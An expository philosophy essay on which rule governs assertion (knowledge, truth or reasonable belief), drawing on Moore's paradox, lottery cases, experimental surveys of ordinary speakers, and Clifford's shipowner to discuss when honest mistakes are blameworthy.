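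John Turri, who defends the knowledge rule, replies that nobody asks "Do you have a reasonable belief about what time the meeting starts?" Mikkel Gerken answers that a similar question about which horse will win would be fairly natural at a racecourse. If he is right, people ask about knowledge when they can expect the speaker to have it, as with meetings and trains, and ask only about reasonable belief when they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument from challenges as the least compelling argument for the knowledge rule, and it does seem weak.

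### Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they might well be true, such as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". The sentence is consistent, since dogs could bark without the speaker knowing. Benton also points out that the absurdity disappears when such a sentence follows "if". A person can sensibly say, "If it is raining and I don't know it, I will get wet on my way out."

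The knowledge rule explains what is wrong with asserting "p, but I don't know that p":

1. Under the rule, a speaker may assert the sentence only if she knows the whole of it.
2. Someone who knows two things together knows each of them. The speaker would have to know p, and would also have to know that she does not know p.
3. Whatever a person knows is true. If the speaker knows that she does not know p, then she does not know p.
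4. She would therefore have to both know p and not know p, which is impossible.

So nobody can assert the sentence without breaking the rule, whatever the facts are. The truth rule does not have this result, because the sentence can be true. Benton argues that the reasonable-belief rule does not have it either, at least on its own. A person could have good reason to believe both that it is raining and that she does not know it.

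Moore explained the absurdity without mentioning a rule. He thought that when you assert something, you imply that you know it. Someone who says "dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" therefore implies that she knows dogs bark while saying that she doesn't. Benton agrees that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, but he thinks this needs explaining and that the knowledge rule explains it. A person who gives an order represents herself as having the authority to give it, because people without the authority may not give orders. Likewise, if only people who know something have the authority to assert it, then asserting it represents the speaker as knowing it.

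Graham accepts for the sake of argument that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, but denies that this requires a rule. He cites Peter van Elswyk's proposal that every plain declarative sentence contains a silent "I know", just as some sentences contain a spoken "I think". Moore's sentence would then clash with itself because of its meaning. Graham also suggests that people might represent themselves as knowing because the usual point of asserting something is to pass on knowledge. Similarly, someone who walks into a shop represents himself as interested in buying something, but he breaks no rule if he only wants to get out of the rain. A speaker who deliberately gives a false impression of what she knows would be doing wrong even without a rule for assertion, since misleading people is generally wrong.

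Another difficulty is that "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" also sounds wrong. Jason Stanley took this as evidence that people may assert only what is certain. Williamson had already suggested a different explanation, that ordinary speakers tend to apply the same standards to certainty as to knowledge. He may be right, but his explanation weakens any argument that relies on how such sentences sound. Moore's sentence is good evidence that assertion has some special connection with knowledge, but it is much less clear whether that connection is a rule.

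### The lottery ticket

Lottery cases test whether strong evidence is enough to make an assertion proper. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and the organisers have held the draw but not announced the result. In Whiting's version, Elliot tells Stanley "Your ticket didn't win", knowing only the odds. His statement has a 999,999 in a million chance of being true, and we can suppose it is true. Many people still think he should not flatly assert it and does not know it. Adding more tickets does not seem to change this. Williamson concluded that such an assertion is improper because the speaker lacks knowledge, and that no probability short of certainty would be enough.

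The case is awkward for the truth rule, even with its demand for evidence, because Elliot meets both requirements. Weiner, who defends the truth rule, attributes the problem to the rules of conversation. Stanley already knows the odds, so there would be no point in telling him that he had lost unless Elliot had heard something. Elliot therefore falsely implies that he has inside information. Whiting, who is also sympathetic to the truth rule, objects that Elliot might have some inside information, for example about how the balls are weighted, and still not know that Stanley had lost. Elliot would then not be implying anything false, so Weiner's explanation would not apply.

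Others deny that lottery claims are always improper. Suppose that a friend buys a ticket, convinces himself that he has won, and announces that he is quitting his job. "Don't be crazy: your ticket didn't win" seems the right thing to tell him. Whiting replies that the friend could still retort "You don't know that!", and that the need to stop him may simply outweigh the rule. But Benton himself gives lottery cases little weight, because some people who accept the knowledge rule do not find such assertions improper. (Elliot could also avoid the problem by saying that the ticket has *almost certainly* lost, which is a claim about probability.)

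None of these arguments involves anyone quite like the clerk. Elliot knows he has only the odds to go on, and the speaker of Moore's sentence announces her own ignorance. The clerk thinks she knows the platform, and has every reason to think so. A weaker rule would allow people to assert p only if they are justified in believing that they *know* p. Whiting mentions that John Koethe has defended a similar rule. Elliot breaks this rule because he has no good reason to think he knows. Moore's speaker breaks it too, assuming she can follow the four steps above and see that nobody could know what she is asserting. The rule would also entitle hearers to ask speakers how they know. But the clerk doesn't break it, so the way people talk about knowledge does not show whether she broke a rule, and philosophers have to judge cases like hers directly.

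### The speaker who did everything right

Marsili describes a woman called Francesca, who keeps a collection of rocks in a very secure safe. A friend asks whether she owns any meteorites, and she replies that she has a tiny one at home. She does not know that thieves emptied the safe that afternoon. It would be unfair to reproach her, and many philosophers conclude that she was permitted to say this, and therefore that the rule of assertion requires neither knowledge nor truth.

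It is also hard to see what Francesca should have said instead. The truth rule alone would have permitted her to say "No, I don't have one", though she would have considered that a lie. The knowledge rule would have forbidden both answers, so she could only have stayed silent or said something weaker, like "I think so". But she had no more reason to hedge that evening than on any other.

Some correct assertions also break the knowledge rule. Suppose someone in a café asks a man the time, and he looks at the clock and says that it is 4.35. He is right, but only because the clock stopped at 4.35 several days ago and he happened to look at the right moment. Most philosophers would say that he has a true and reasonable belief but not knowledge. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. The man seems to have answered properly, but under the knowledge rule he should not have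 given that answer.

Williamson replies that Francesca broke the rule but has an excuse. In a passage that Benton quotes, he wrote that a person may "reasonably do something impermissible" because she reasonably but wrongly thinks it is permissible. DeRose makes the same distinction by saying that an assertion has *primary* propriety if the speaker is in fact following the rule, and *secondary* propriety if she has good reason to think that she is. Francesca's answer has only secondary propriety. The distinction also makes it less of a problem that the truth rule permitted her to say "No, I don't have one", since that answer would have had only primary propriety.

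Other rules certainly work in this way. Graham describes a driver called Doreen, from a study by Turri and Peter Blouw, who has just had her car serviced. Her speedometer shows 55 miles an hour, which is the limit, but the mechanic made a mistake and she is doing 65. Doreen is speeding, and nobody would blame her for it. Benton suspects that philosophers who think Francesca broke no rule have noticed her excuse and mistaken it for permission, a mistake that people do sometimes make about drivers like Doreen. (Researchers have tested whether people make the same mistake about assertions.)

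### Whether the excuse is really a second rule

Critics think this reply undermines the knowledge rule. Francesca has an excuse only because she had good reason to think that she knew. A speaker who had merely hoped that the meteorite was still there would have no excuse, and neither would a clerk who relied on last year's timetable. So defenders of the knowledge rule seem to have two standards for assertions, one requiring the speaker to know and a lower one requiring her to have good reason to think she knows. The critics argue that if meeting the lower standard is enough to make her assertion acceptable, that standard must be the real rule. Lackey calls the distinction between primary and secondary propriety "spurious".

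Taken by itself, this argument proves too much. The same reasoning would turn a speed limit of 55 into a rule against driving at what you have reason to think is more than 55, and the rule against burying the living into a rule against burying people who seem to be alive. As Benton points out, anyone who tries to keep a rule has to rely on her own view of whether its conditions hold, so every rule of this kind automatically produces a second standard for people trying to follow it. The excuse therefore does not become a second rule *of assertion*, any more than Doreen's excuse becomes a second speed limit.

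But we know that Doreen broke a rule because there is a sign by the road, and we can also see why the limit applies to a car's actual speed, since a car at 65 is dangerous whatever its speedometer shows. The rule for assertion is not written down, so philosophers have to infer it from how people talk and from what they think of cases like Francesca's. Peter Pagin has pointed out that those judgments are not labelled "primary" and "secondary". If Williamson may treat the judgment that Francesca did nothing wrong as a judgment about her excuse, his opponents can treat judgments that favour him in the same way.

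Whiting defends the truth rule in a similar way. As Gerken and Petersen report, he distinguishes between *there being* warrant to assert something and a speaker's *having* that warrant. There is warrant to assert a statement as long as it is true, but a speaker has that warrant only if they know the statement is true. On this view, there was warrant to assert that Stanley's ticket had lost, but Elliot did not have it. Whiting can then agree with nearly everything Williamson says about lotteries and still hold that truth is the basic standard.

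If the clerk finds out that the train has moved, she should run after the traveller and say "Sorry, it's platform 7", but that doesn't necessarily mean she broke a rule by telling him the wrong platform. John MacFarlane attributes her duty to correct herself to a separate rule, which requires speakers to retract an assertion if it turns out not to be true. That seems plausible, because people often have to put right things that they were entitled to do. A host who learns that the oysters he served in good faith were bad should ring his guests at once, but he didn't break a rule by serving them.

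The two sides may also have different kinds of rule in mind. Graham asks about a social norm, a standard that people teach their children and enforce with praise and blame. We probably don't have a social norm against false assertions if nobody enforces it against careful speakers. Williamson asks which rule makes assertion the kind of act it is, and Graham agrees that such a rule could go unenforced, like the rules against contact in professional basketball. So the clerk may have broken Williamson's rule without breaking a social norm.

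The excuse reply defends the knowledge rule by showing that it is compatible with not blaming the clerk. But neither this reply nor the evidence from conversation gives any reason to think that she broke a rule. The reasonable-belief rule explains more simply why her answer seems acceptable, though it makes it harder to explain why something also seems wrong with the answer. Marsili's proposal addresses this difficulty.

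### A teacher who asserts what she does not believe

In all these cases the speaker believes what she says, but Lackey argued that a proper assertion does not require belief. In one of her examples, a teacher called Stella firmly believes in creationism. Stella knows that scientists agree that humans evolved, and she recognises that the evidence supports them, but she does not change her mind. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks that Stella, as a teacher, is right to say this, and calls it a *selfless* assertion.

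If so, Stella is a counterexample to both the belief rule and the knowledge rule, because she does not believe what she says and therefore does not know it. She also breaks Kvanvig's version of the reasonable-belief rule, which requires her to hold the belief. But she follows Lackey's version, which requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe p and that this be at least part of the reason why she asserts it. The evidence supports evolution, and that is why Stella teaches it.

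Stella's statement is supported and correct but not sincere, like that of the clerk whose dream convinced her that the train would leave from platform 7, and who said 4 to mislead the traveller. The second part of Lackey's rule is meant to separate such speakers. The clerk says 4 because she thinks it is false, and the fact that the timetable supports it seems to play no part in her choice. (It might play some part if she picked 4 because a traveller would find it believable, and then the rule would be harder to apply.)

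The two speakers also raise a problem for some definitions of lying. Philosophers who no longer think a liar must intend to deceive may have to say that Stella is lying to her pupils, since she asserts something she believes is false. That seems harsh, but if she is not lying, something other than the mismatch between statement and belief must explain why the clerk is lying.

Defenders of the knowledge rule have tried in various ways to explain why Stella's assertion seems proper. They could say that her duty as a teacher outweighs the rule, as the father's duty to his sons outweighs any reason to tell the killer the truth. A case outside the classroom gives this explanation some support. Suppose that a close friend asks Stella over dinner where she thinks human beings came from. If she replied only "from *Homo erectus*", her friend could later complain that she had not been frank with him,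 even though her evidence had not changed since that morning. Her friend wants to know what *she* thinks, whereas her pupils want to learn what the evidence shows and hardly care about her private opinion.

Rachel McKinnon builds this difference into her version of the reasonable-belief rule. In her version, the requirements depend on the setting, and a teacher may have to teach what it is rational to believe. Without some such addition, the rule seems too permissive, because it doesn't explicitly forbid people to assert what they think is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers therefore require both justification and belief, but then they have to find something wrong with Stella's lesson.

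Stella does believe that the scientific evidence strongly supports human evolution, so she could also avoid the conflict by telling her pupils that. Her difficulty arises only because she believes something her evidence doesn't support. A speaker who takes care that her beliefs are supported will rarely have to choose between stating her belief and stating what the evidence supports. Stella has failed to take that care, and neither plain answer makes up for it, because she would either misinform the class or assert something she doesn't believe.

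### Truth as the aim of assertion

Marsili starts from two observations that seem to conflict. People criticise false assertions for being false, which suggests that truth is required, but they do not reproach a careful speaker like Francesca, which suggests that it isn't. He thinks both observations are correct and seem to conflict only because philosophers have confused the *rules* of an activity with its *aim*. An action that breaks a rule is not permitted, whereas one that misses its aim is unsuccessful. The aim of taking a penalty in football is to score, but there is no rule that a player may take one only if he scores, so his supporters can groan when he misses without accusing him of cheating.

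On this view, truth is the aim of assertion. The clerk's answer was false, so it failed as an assertion, but it was still permitted. The aim belongs to the practice and need not be the speaker's own. A chess player may be playing for a draw, but the aim of chess is still checkmate. Similarly, a liar may succeed in her own aim of saying something false, but her statement fails as an assertion.

Marsili also offers a test for telling aims from rules. A condition is probably an aim if competent and careful people can typically try to meet it and fail, and probably a rule if they can't. A good striker can try to score and miss, but a careful chess player who tries to move a bishop diagonally is unlikely to fail. Some rules look like exceptions. A footballer can easily touch the ball with his hand by accident, but Marsili points out that the rule in force when he was writing prohibited only deliberate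 contact. He suspects that most rules are like this, because punishing people for accidents would be unfair. Careful speakers sometimes try to say something true and fail, so by this test truth is an aim.

The aim of truth alone does not settle what people may assert. Guesses also aim at truth, yet a clerk who says "4, at a guess" needs much less evidence than one who says "platform 4". Marsili therefore suggests combining the aim with a rule that does not require truth, such as the reasonable-belief rule. In the later paper *Affermazioni e verità fra regole e scopi*, Marsili (2022) explores whether the limits on assertion could instead follow from the aim and general principles of cooperation. The resulting limits are loose and depend on context.

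Turri objected in 2020 that there is no puzzle for the aim to solve, because the two observations are consistent and a factive rule can explain both. In his view, Francesca's assertion was defective because she broke the rule, but nobody reproaches her because she had an excuse. Marsili replied that he had never claimed the observations were inconsistent, only that a good theory has to explain both. He added that even if a factive rule can do so, that only makes the two theories equal on this point, and that Turri had not answered the test.

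The test is open to doubt, however. Doreen did her best to keep to the speed limit and failed, but the speed limit is still a rule. Marsili can say that such cases are unusual and that his test concerns what *typically* happens. But a careful clerk with a current timetable hardly ever gives the wrong platform either. If rare failures are enough to make something an aim, keeping to the speed limit is an aim too. If failures have to be common, truth would count as an aim when people talk about ancient history and as a rule when they read out train times.

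## How ordinary speakers judge well-founded false assertions

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute think their view fits the way people judge assertions. Since 2013, several researchers have tested this by asking people who have probably never heard of the dispute. Participants read a story about someone who has good reason to believe something false, then say whether she should assert it. Most should say no if the rule of assertion requires truth, and yes if it requires only reasonable belief.

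The earliest results favoured a factive rule. Turri, in *The test of truth* (2013), described Maria, who owns too many watches to remember them all and keeps an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. When participants read that the inventory was right about the watch, only 3% said that Maria should not tell her guest she has one. When they read that it was wrong, 80% said so, although Maria's evidence was the same.

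Turri had first asked these participants whether the watch was in the collection, which might have made them think about truth and forget about evidence. So he asked other people only whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she had the watch, and 68% of them still said she should not claim to have it. The stakes made no clear difference either. The share who gave this answer was 71% when a curious neighbour asked about the watch, 65% when an insurance appraiser asked, and 74% when a federal prosecutor asked.

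In another version, participants chose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was wrong, the most common choice was "I probably do have one", which is arguably true given her evidence. But a surprising number thought Maria should deny having the watch, which would be a lie because she believes she has it. These participants seem to have chosen the answer that was actually true rather than judging what she was entitled to say.

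### Results in the other direction

Kneer got very different answers in *The norm of assertion* (2018). In one of his stories, June is at a station when a friend asks her the time over the phone. The platform clock shows 5.30, but it stopped weeks ago and the time is 4.18. Among participants, 65% said June should say it is 5.30, and 85% said doing so was appropriate or permitted. Fewer than a quarter thought she knew the time. In another story, Bob's friend Jill drove a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He has not heard that she now drives a Mercedes. Here 65% said Bob should tell his wife that Jill drives an American car, and 90% said it would be appropriate.

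Kneer also tested a Gettier case, in which Jill has replaced the Buick with another American car. Only 32% said Bob knew she drove an American car, but nearly everyone approved of his saying so. This is evidence against the knowledge rule in particular, since Bob's statement is true.

In *No Knowledge Required* (2019), Reuter and Brössel retested the Maria case with two changes. They asked some participants whether she was *permitted* to tell her guest about the watch, instead of whether she should. For some participants, they also left out the sentence saying that Maria knew her records (now an electronic database) were imperfect. Maria does not have the watch in any version.

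| Does the story say that Maria knows the database is imperfect? | Should she say it? | Is she permitted to say it? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 18.5% yes | 76.9% yes |
| no | 62.5% yes | 87.8% yes |

Reuter and Brössel then compared a supported false statement with an unsupported true one. In one story, Maria says that the Rolex is in her safe, where she has seen it lately, but a burglar has taken it. In the other, she has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that it is not there, which is true only because of the burglar. Of those who read about the false statement, 91% said that she was permitted to make it, compared with 26% for the true one. (Another quarter of those who read about the true statement did not know.)

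The largest of these studies is Kneer (2021), *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*. It recruited 1,091 people, who answered in their own languages, and analysed 1,036 of their responses. In the first experiment, which used the story of Jill's car, participants judged whether Bob should say that the car was American. When the car was German, 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese said he should. Approval was higher when his statement was true.

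The second experiment tested whether belief without good evidence is enough. At an airport, a woman asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he says gate 24. When the story said he had read this on the departures board, 96% to 99% of participants in each country approved of his answer. When it said he could not find the flight and only had a hunch, approval fell to 12% in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan, although most participants agreed that he believed what he said. Together, the two experiments support the reasonable-belief rule over both the truth rule and the belief rule.

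### What "should" asks

One explanation for the conflict is that "should" has two meanings. It can mean that a rule requires an action, or that the action would help a person achieve her aims. Suppose someone moves your keys from a drawer to a shelf while you are out. In one sense you should not look in the drawer, because the keys aren't there, but you would break no rule by looking. In the same way, a controller who overhears the clerk might tell her "you should say platform 7" without criticising her.

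Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann tested this explanation in 2021. As Graham reports, they gave 202 people nearly the same story as Turri's, and 89% said that Maria should not claim to have the watch. They then asked those people why. Among those who could pick any number of three reasons, 91% picked that Maria would otherwise fail in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation. Others had to choose whether she would only fail in her intention or also break a rule, and 64% chose the answer that she would break no rule. So most of the people who seemed to support a factive rule were probably not talking about a rule at all. But 35% said that she would break one, and they are too many to dismiss as careless readers.

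Marsili and Wiegmann also rewrote the story, for instance by changing its tenses, so that participants would take "should" to be about rules. According to Kneer and Marsili, most participants then understood the word that way, and their answers favoured the reasonable-belief rule.

The effect of the sentence about imperfect records is less clear. Reuter and Brössel thought it gave Maria a reason for doubt, and some of their participants said she should have checked. But Marsili and Wiegmann left the sentence out of their first experiment too, and 89% still said no. Other differences between the stories may matter more. In Reuter and Brössel's version, Maria has already answered her guest when the question is asked. Their story without the sentence also says that the database was wrong "unbeknownst to Maria", which draws attention to what she could have known.

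### Whose point of view

Another explanation is that participants sometimes answer from the point of view of the person in the story. Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, argued that Kneer's answer options had encouraged this for one question but not for the other. Participants could answer the question about what Bob should say with a plain yes or no. But when Kneer asked whether Bob knew it, the options were that he "really knows" and that he "merely believes", which reminded them that things might not be as Bob thought. Turri gave 201 Americans the story of Jill's car with matching options for the two questions. These were the results when the car was German:

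| Options | Bob should say it | Bob knows it |
|---|---|---|
| "should" or "should not"; "knows" or "doesn't know" | 93% | 60% |
| "actually should" or "only thinks he should"; "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows" | 22% | 2% |

The 60% figure is good evidence for Turri's explanation. Nobody can know that Jill drives an American car if she drives a German one, so many participants must have been describing how things seemed to Bob. They may have done the same when they said what he should say. Comparing an answer from the table's first row with one from its second will therefore exaggerate the gap between knowledge and proper assertion.

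But the 22% is hard to interpret. Bob wants to tell his wife the truth, and he won't be doing so if he says that the car is American. Someone who takes "should" to be about Bob's aims could therefore answer that he "only thinks he should" say it, without believing that any rule forbids it. The option "thinks she lied" caused a similar problem in the experiments on lying.

Judging Bob from his own point of view is not necessarily a mistake either. If the rule requires reasonable belief, he should be judged on the evidence available to him, which is roughly what his point of view contains. People also do not simply approve of whatever seems right to the speaker. The Maria who has forgotten her watch feels sure that she is telling the truth, but only a quarter of participants said she was permitted to answer as she did.

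Turri also makes his own claim more modest in his reply. He says that knowledge is a *central* norm of assertion but allows exceptions, much as people should give to charity but do nothing wrong by not giving today. He accepts that Kneer has some initial evidence that what people should assert differs from what they are permitted to assert. This concession is significant because the philosophers' knowledge rule was meant to define when people are permitted to assert something.

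### The Korean experiments

In *Knowledge and Assertion in Korean*, Turri and Park tested whether Turri's earlier results hold outside English. In one experiment, SeYoung consults an accurate but imperfect inventory of her stamps. Koreans rated whether she should say that she has a particular stamp, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should not") to 7 ("definitely should"). The average rating was 4.74 when the inventory was right about the stamp and 2.98 when it was wrong. Americans who read a translation gave more extreme ratings, averaging 6.23 and 2.41. In both countries, the average fell from above the scale's midpoint to below it when the statement was false.

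These results are hard to compare with Kneer's from Germany and Japan, because the Korean experiments used "should" and imperfect records, as the original watch story did. In a second experiment, a personnel manager checks an equally good list of employees, and Koreans rated whether he had good evidence that a certain person worked for the company. Their average was 4.63 when the list was right but only 3.68, below the midpoint of the scale, when it was wrong. Many participants seem to have thought that the false statement was poorly supported. This raises another doubt, because someone who accepts the reasonable-belief rule would also disapprove of a poorly supported statement. Turri and Park point out that ratings of the manager's *knowledge* were a better predictor of what Koreans thought he should say than ratings of his evidence were. Among the Americans, both ratings predicted it.

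A third experiment compared knowledge with certainty. In the story, a hiker briefly examines some spring water, which really is safe, and either "knows" it is safe or "is certain" that it is. Koreans were more willing to say that she should tell other hikers when she knew (4.59) than when she was certain (3.88). The reasonable-belief rule also predicts this difference, because a person who knows something normally has good grounds for it, whereas one can be certain for no good reason.

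### Permitted or merely excused

Defenders of factive rules can still say that participants approve of well-founded false statements because they confuse an excuse with permission. In his 2013 paper, Turri looked for this confusion by comparing the story of Doreen, the driver with the faulty speedometer, with one about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is a rare silver dollar in his library, not knowing that a thief has just taken it. Almost nobody thought that either should be criticised. Only 49% said there was any sense in which it was incorrect for Doreen to drive at that speed, although they had all just agreed that she was over the limit, and 46% said the same of Robert's statement. Turri concluded that people treat the two cases alike because both break a rule.

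The experiment shows that people are often reluctant to call blameless rule-breaking incorrect. It provides less evidence about Robert. With only 65 participants across both stories, it could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two cases. Kneer and Marsili add that "incorrect" can just mean "untrue".

Marsili and Wiegmann also argue that if participants were confusing excuses with permission, only about half should approve of well-founded false statements, as with Doreen. In most of the later studies, at least three quarters approved. This argument is not conclusive, because the studies asked different questions. Earlier work by Turri and Peter Blouw suggests a better test. They found that people stop denying that a blameless person broke a rule once they can answer that she broke it unintentionally. When Marsili and Wiegmann offered participants a similar answer about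 a well-founded false statement, almost nobody chose it, and the great majority said that the speaker had not broken any rule.

### Taking a false statement back

Experiments on retraction test whether people expect a speaker to take back a claim that proves false. In a 2014 study by Knobe and Yalcin, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then George gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants did not think Sally's statement was false, but they agreed that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer repeated the experiment but asked whether she was *required* to take it back, and participants did not think she was.

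Kneer also described John, who said at age five that fish sticks were delicious but no longer likes them at twenty-five. Participants disagreed with his sister's claim that he was required to take back what he had said. Kneer and Marsili think these results fit the view that truth is the aim of assertion. On that view, a speaker has good reason to withdraw a false statement but is not required to.

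The evidence for applying this to the clerk is thin. The clerk made a plain factual claim that was false, whereas John was not wrong about what he liked when he was five, and Sally only said where Joe might be. Knobe and Yalcin did include a version in which Sally says that Joe *is* in Boston, but only as a comparison, and in that story she first concludes that there is no way to know for sure, so it is not much like a well-founded mistake. In a 2023 study, people showed some support for requiring a retraction from someone who had publicly called a basketball player lousy before he won an award, but they may just have thought that the speaker had been unfair to him. A requirement to correct the mistake seems most plausible when a listener will miss a train if the speaker stays silent, and none of these stories includes such a listener.

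### From survey answers to rules

Turri compares the rules of assertion to those of grammar. Competent speakers can tell that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, so their judgments are evidence of what the rules are. This seems reasonable, but only if participants are judging whether the speaker followed a rule, rather than what would help her or whether they would forgive her. The share of Americans who answered that Bob should say Jill's car was American, when it was German, ranged from 22% to 93% depending on the wording of the question and the answer options, so no single percentage is enough to establish what the rule is.

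How much the answers prove also depends on the kind of rule. If the rule is an enforced social norm of the sort Graham describes, it matters a great deal that most participants see nothing wrong with a well-founded false statement. Researchers can also test for enforcement without using the word "should". In a 2023 study that Kneer and Marsili describe, Pozzi and Mazzarella found that speakers who confidently said something false did not lose credibility if they had good evidence, whereas those who confidently said something true without good evidence lost some. The same results are weaker evidence against Williamson's rule, which could exist even if nobody enforced it.

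Most participants answered online in a few rich countries, and Kneer says it is too early to claim a universal norm without studies of small-scale societies. Participants also learned the facts from a narrator and had nothing at stake. A traveller who has just missed his train might judge the clerk more harshly. Even if everyone approved of her answer, that would not show that their standard is the best one, because travellers might be better off if clerks followed a stricter one.

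## When an honest mistake is the speaker's fault

A traveller who misses his train because of the clerk's mistake may accept that she told him what she believed and still think she should have known better. If she was sincere, she did not lie, but she may still have been careless, a fault Augustine found in some sincere speakers. Defenders of the knowledge rule excuse her if she had good reason to think she knew, but whether she did depends on how she formed her belief.

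### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford gave the best-known example in his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*. A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that she is old and has often needed repairs, and people have hinted that she may not be seaworthy. This troubles him, because an overhaul would cost a great deal. Before she sails, he overcomes his doubts by telling himself that she has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect families looking for a better life, and that it is ungenerous to suspect her builders of dishonesty. He becomes sincerely convinced that she is safe, and he collects the insurance money when she sinks in mid-ocean.

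If a passenger had asked Clifford's shipowner whether the ship was sound, he would have said yes and meant it. Clifford still held him guilty of the passengers' deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship is sound and completes this voyage and many others. He thought the owner would be just as guilty, because an action is right or wrong when a person does it and later luck cannot alter that. In his second example, which is about speech, agitators on an island publicly accuse the followers of a minority religion of stealing children to convert them. They have little evidence and have not looked for more, although it would be easy to find. The agitators are disgraced if an inquiry clears the accused. But even if it finds the accused guilty, Clifford wrote, the agitators "would not be innocent, they would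 only be not found out". On his view they are equally at fault whether their accusation is true or false, because the fault lies in how they formed their belief.

Clifford's premise is only that the two shipowners were equally at fault in believing what they did. It is hard to see how it could be otherwise, since they had the same evidence and treated it in the same way. The owner of the sunken ship has hundreds of deaths to answer for and the owner of the lucky ship has none, but that difference affects what each of them owes to other people, not how much they were at fault for their beliefs.

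### Whether people can help what they believe

Clifford considered the objection that the owner's action was wrong, not his belief. A man could be certain that his ship was sound and still think it his duty to have it examined before trusting so many lives to it. Clifford agreed about the duty but replied that a man who has already made up his mind cannot investigate as fairly as one who is in doubt. This seems right about an owner who inspects the ship himself, but it has less force if he hires a surveyor who doesn't care what the answer is.

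Another objection is that nobody can believe things at will, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control. Williams accepted that we can't decide what to believe. He argued that beliefs have to depend on how the world is, so a man who knew he had formed a belief because he wished it were true would know that this belief did not.

But the shipowner could choose how to handle his doubts. He could have sent for a surveyor, or asked the people who had warned him what they had seen. Similarly, a drunk man can't sober up by deciding to, but he could have refused the last few drinks. Clifford likewise held the owner responsible because he had knowingly and willingly worked himself into believing the ship was safe.

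"Knowingly" is probably too strong. Williams pointed out that when a wish produces a belief, this can't be obvious to the believer. Still, the owner didn't need to know that a wish had produced his belief. He knew that people had warned him and that he had not had the ship examined, which is enough to make him blameworthy. The reply works less well for a naturally cheerful owner who was never warned and never had a doubt to suppress. If he is at fault, it must be for something earlier, such as never having learned to ask about old ships.

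### What care consists of

On Williams's account, someone who seriously wants to know whether a ship is sound wants to believe that it is sound if it is, and rotten if it is rotten. The shipowner wanted only the first of these. His reflections on Providence would have persuaded him that the ship was sound whether or not it was, whereas a surveyor's report would probably have depended on the condition of its timbers.

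Williams distinguished two reasons a person might want a belief to be true. She may want what it describes, as Clifford's shipowner wanted his ship to be sound. Or she may want the belief to be true because it is hers, perhaps having already published it. Clifford's agitators might have started with an honest suspicion and become careless only after they made it public.

Williams thought self-deception, usually treated as a kind of dishonesty, was at least as much a failure of caution. It makes sense to warn the likely victims of swindlers as well as to try to reform the swindlers, and a self-deceiver is both swindler and victim. The shipowner accepted arguments from himself that he would have dismissed if a stranger had used them to sell him the ship.

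A speaker can also be careless without believing anything false or unsupported. Pocius describes an auditor who examines some of a client's figures, correctly concludes that they show no sign of fraud, and sincerely reports this to his boss. Out of laziness, he has not opened the accounts that would have given him the full picture. His report is supported and correct, but he has done his job badly. At the other extreme, a person could avoid all error by never forming an opinion. A clerk who answered every question with "I couldn't say" would never mislead travellers, but she wouldn't help them either. Pocius denies that avoiding error in this way would count as Accuracy in Williams's sense, since the point of the virtue is to acquire true beliefs.

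### How much checking is enough

Clifford concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". This leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. McGinn's review in The New York Review of Books explains Accuracy as doing our utmost "within reasonable limits" to get the best evidence, which raises the same question.

One answer is to compare the burden of a check with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a call to the control room takes a minute and always reveals the right platform, the timetable is wrong about one train in 500, and a traveller sent to the wrong platform loses an hour. A call then saves the traveller about seven seconds on average, so the clerk should not make it. If engineering works are moving one train in 20, a call saves three minutes on average and she should make it. In 1947 the American judge Learned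 Hand proposed a similar test for negligence, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the resulting loss. The shipowner easily fails this test. If there was even a 1% chance that the ship would sink with 300 people aboard, he was risking three deaths on average to save the price of an overhaul.

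The test's weakness is that the speaker has to estimate P herself. If the shipowner had done the calculation, he would have put the probability close to zero, because he had already talked himself out of his doubts. He would also have been comparing a cost to himself with a risk to other people, which makes it tempting to stop checking too soon. Williams noted that a conscientious person who passes on information makes this kind of investment on behalf of those who trust her. The loss she counts should therefore be theirs.

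A speaker who doesn't have time to check can often make a weaker claim. A station clerk who says "The timetable has it on platform 4" does no extra work and lets the traveller decide whether to look at the departures board.

### Perjury

Courts, legislators and research bodies have had to decide which honest mistakes to punish. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1621 (*Perjury*, 2024), a witness commits perjury if he wilfully states on oath "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". The English *Perjury Act 1911* similarly applies to a material statement that a witness "knows to be false or does not believe to be true". The shipowner believed his ship was sound, so he could have sworn to it in court without committing perjury. A witness who has no idea of the answer but gives one confidently can commit perjury, because she doesn't believe what she says.

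Read literally, both provisions apply even if the statement is true, because neither requires it to be false. They would therefore cover the spiteful clerk if she testified that the train left from platform 7 and this was true, but she did not believe it. This fits the subjectivist view that a lie can be a true statement.

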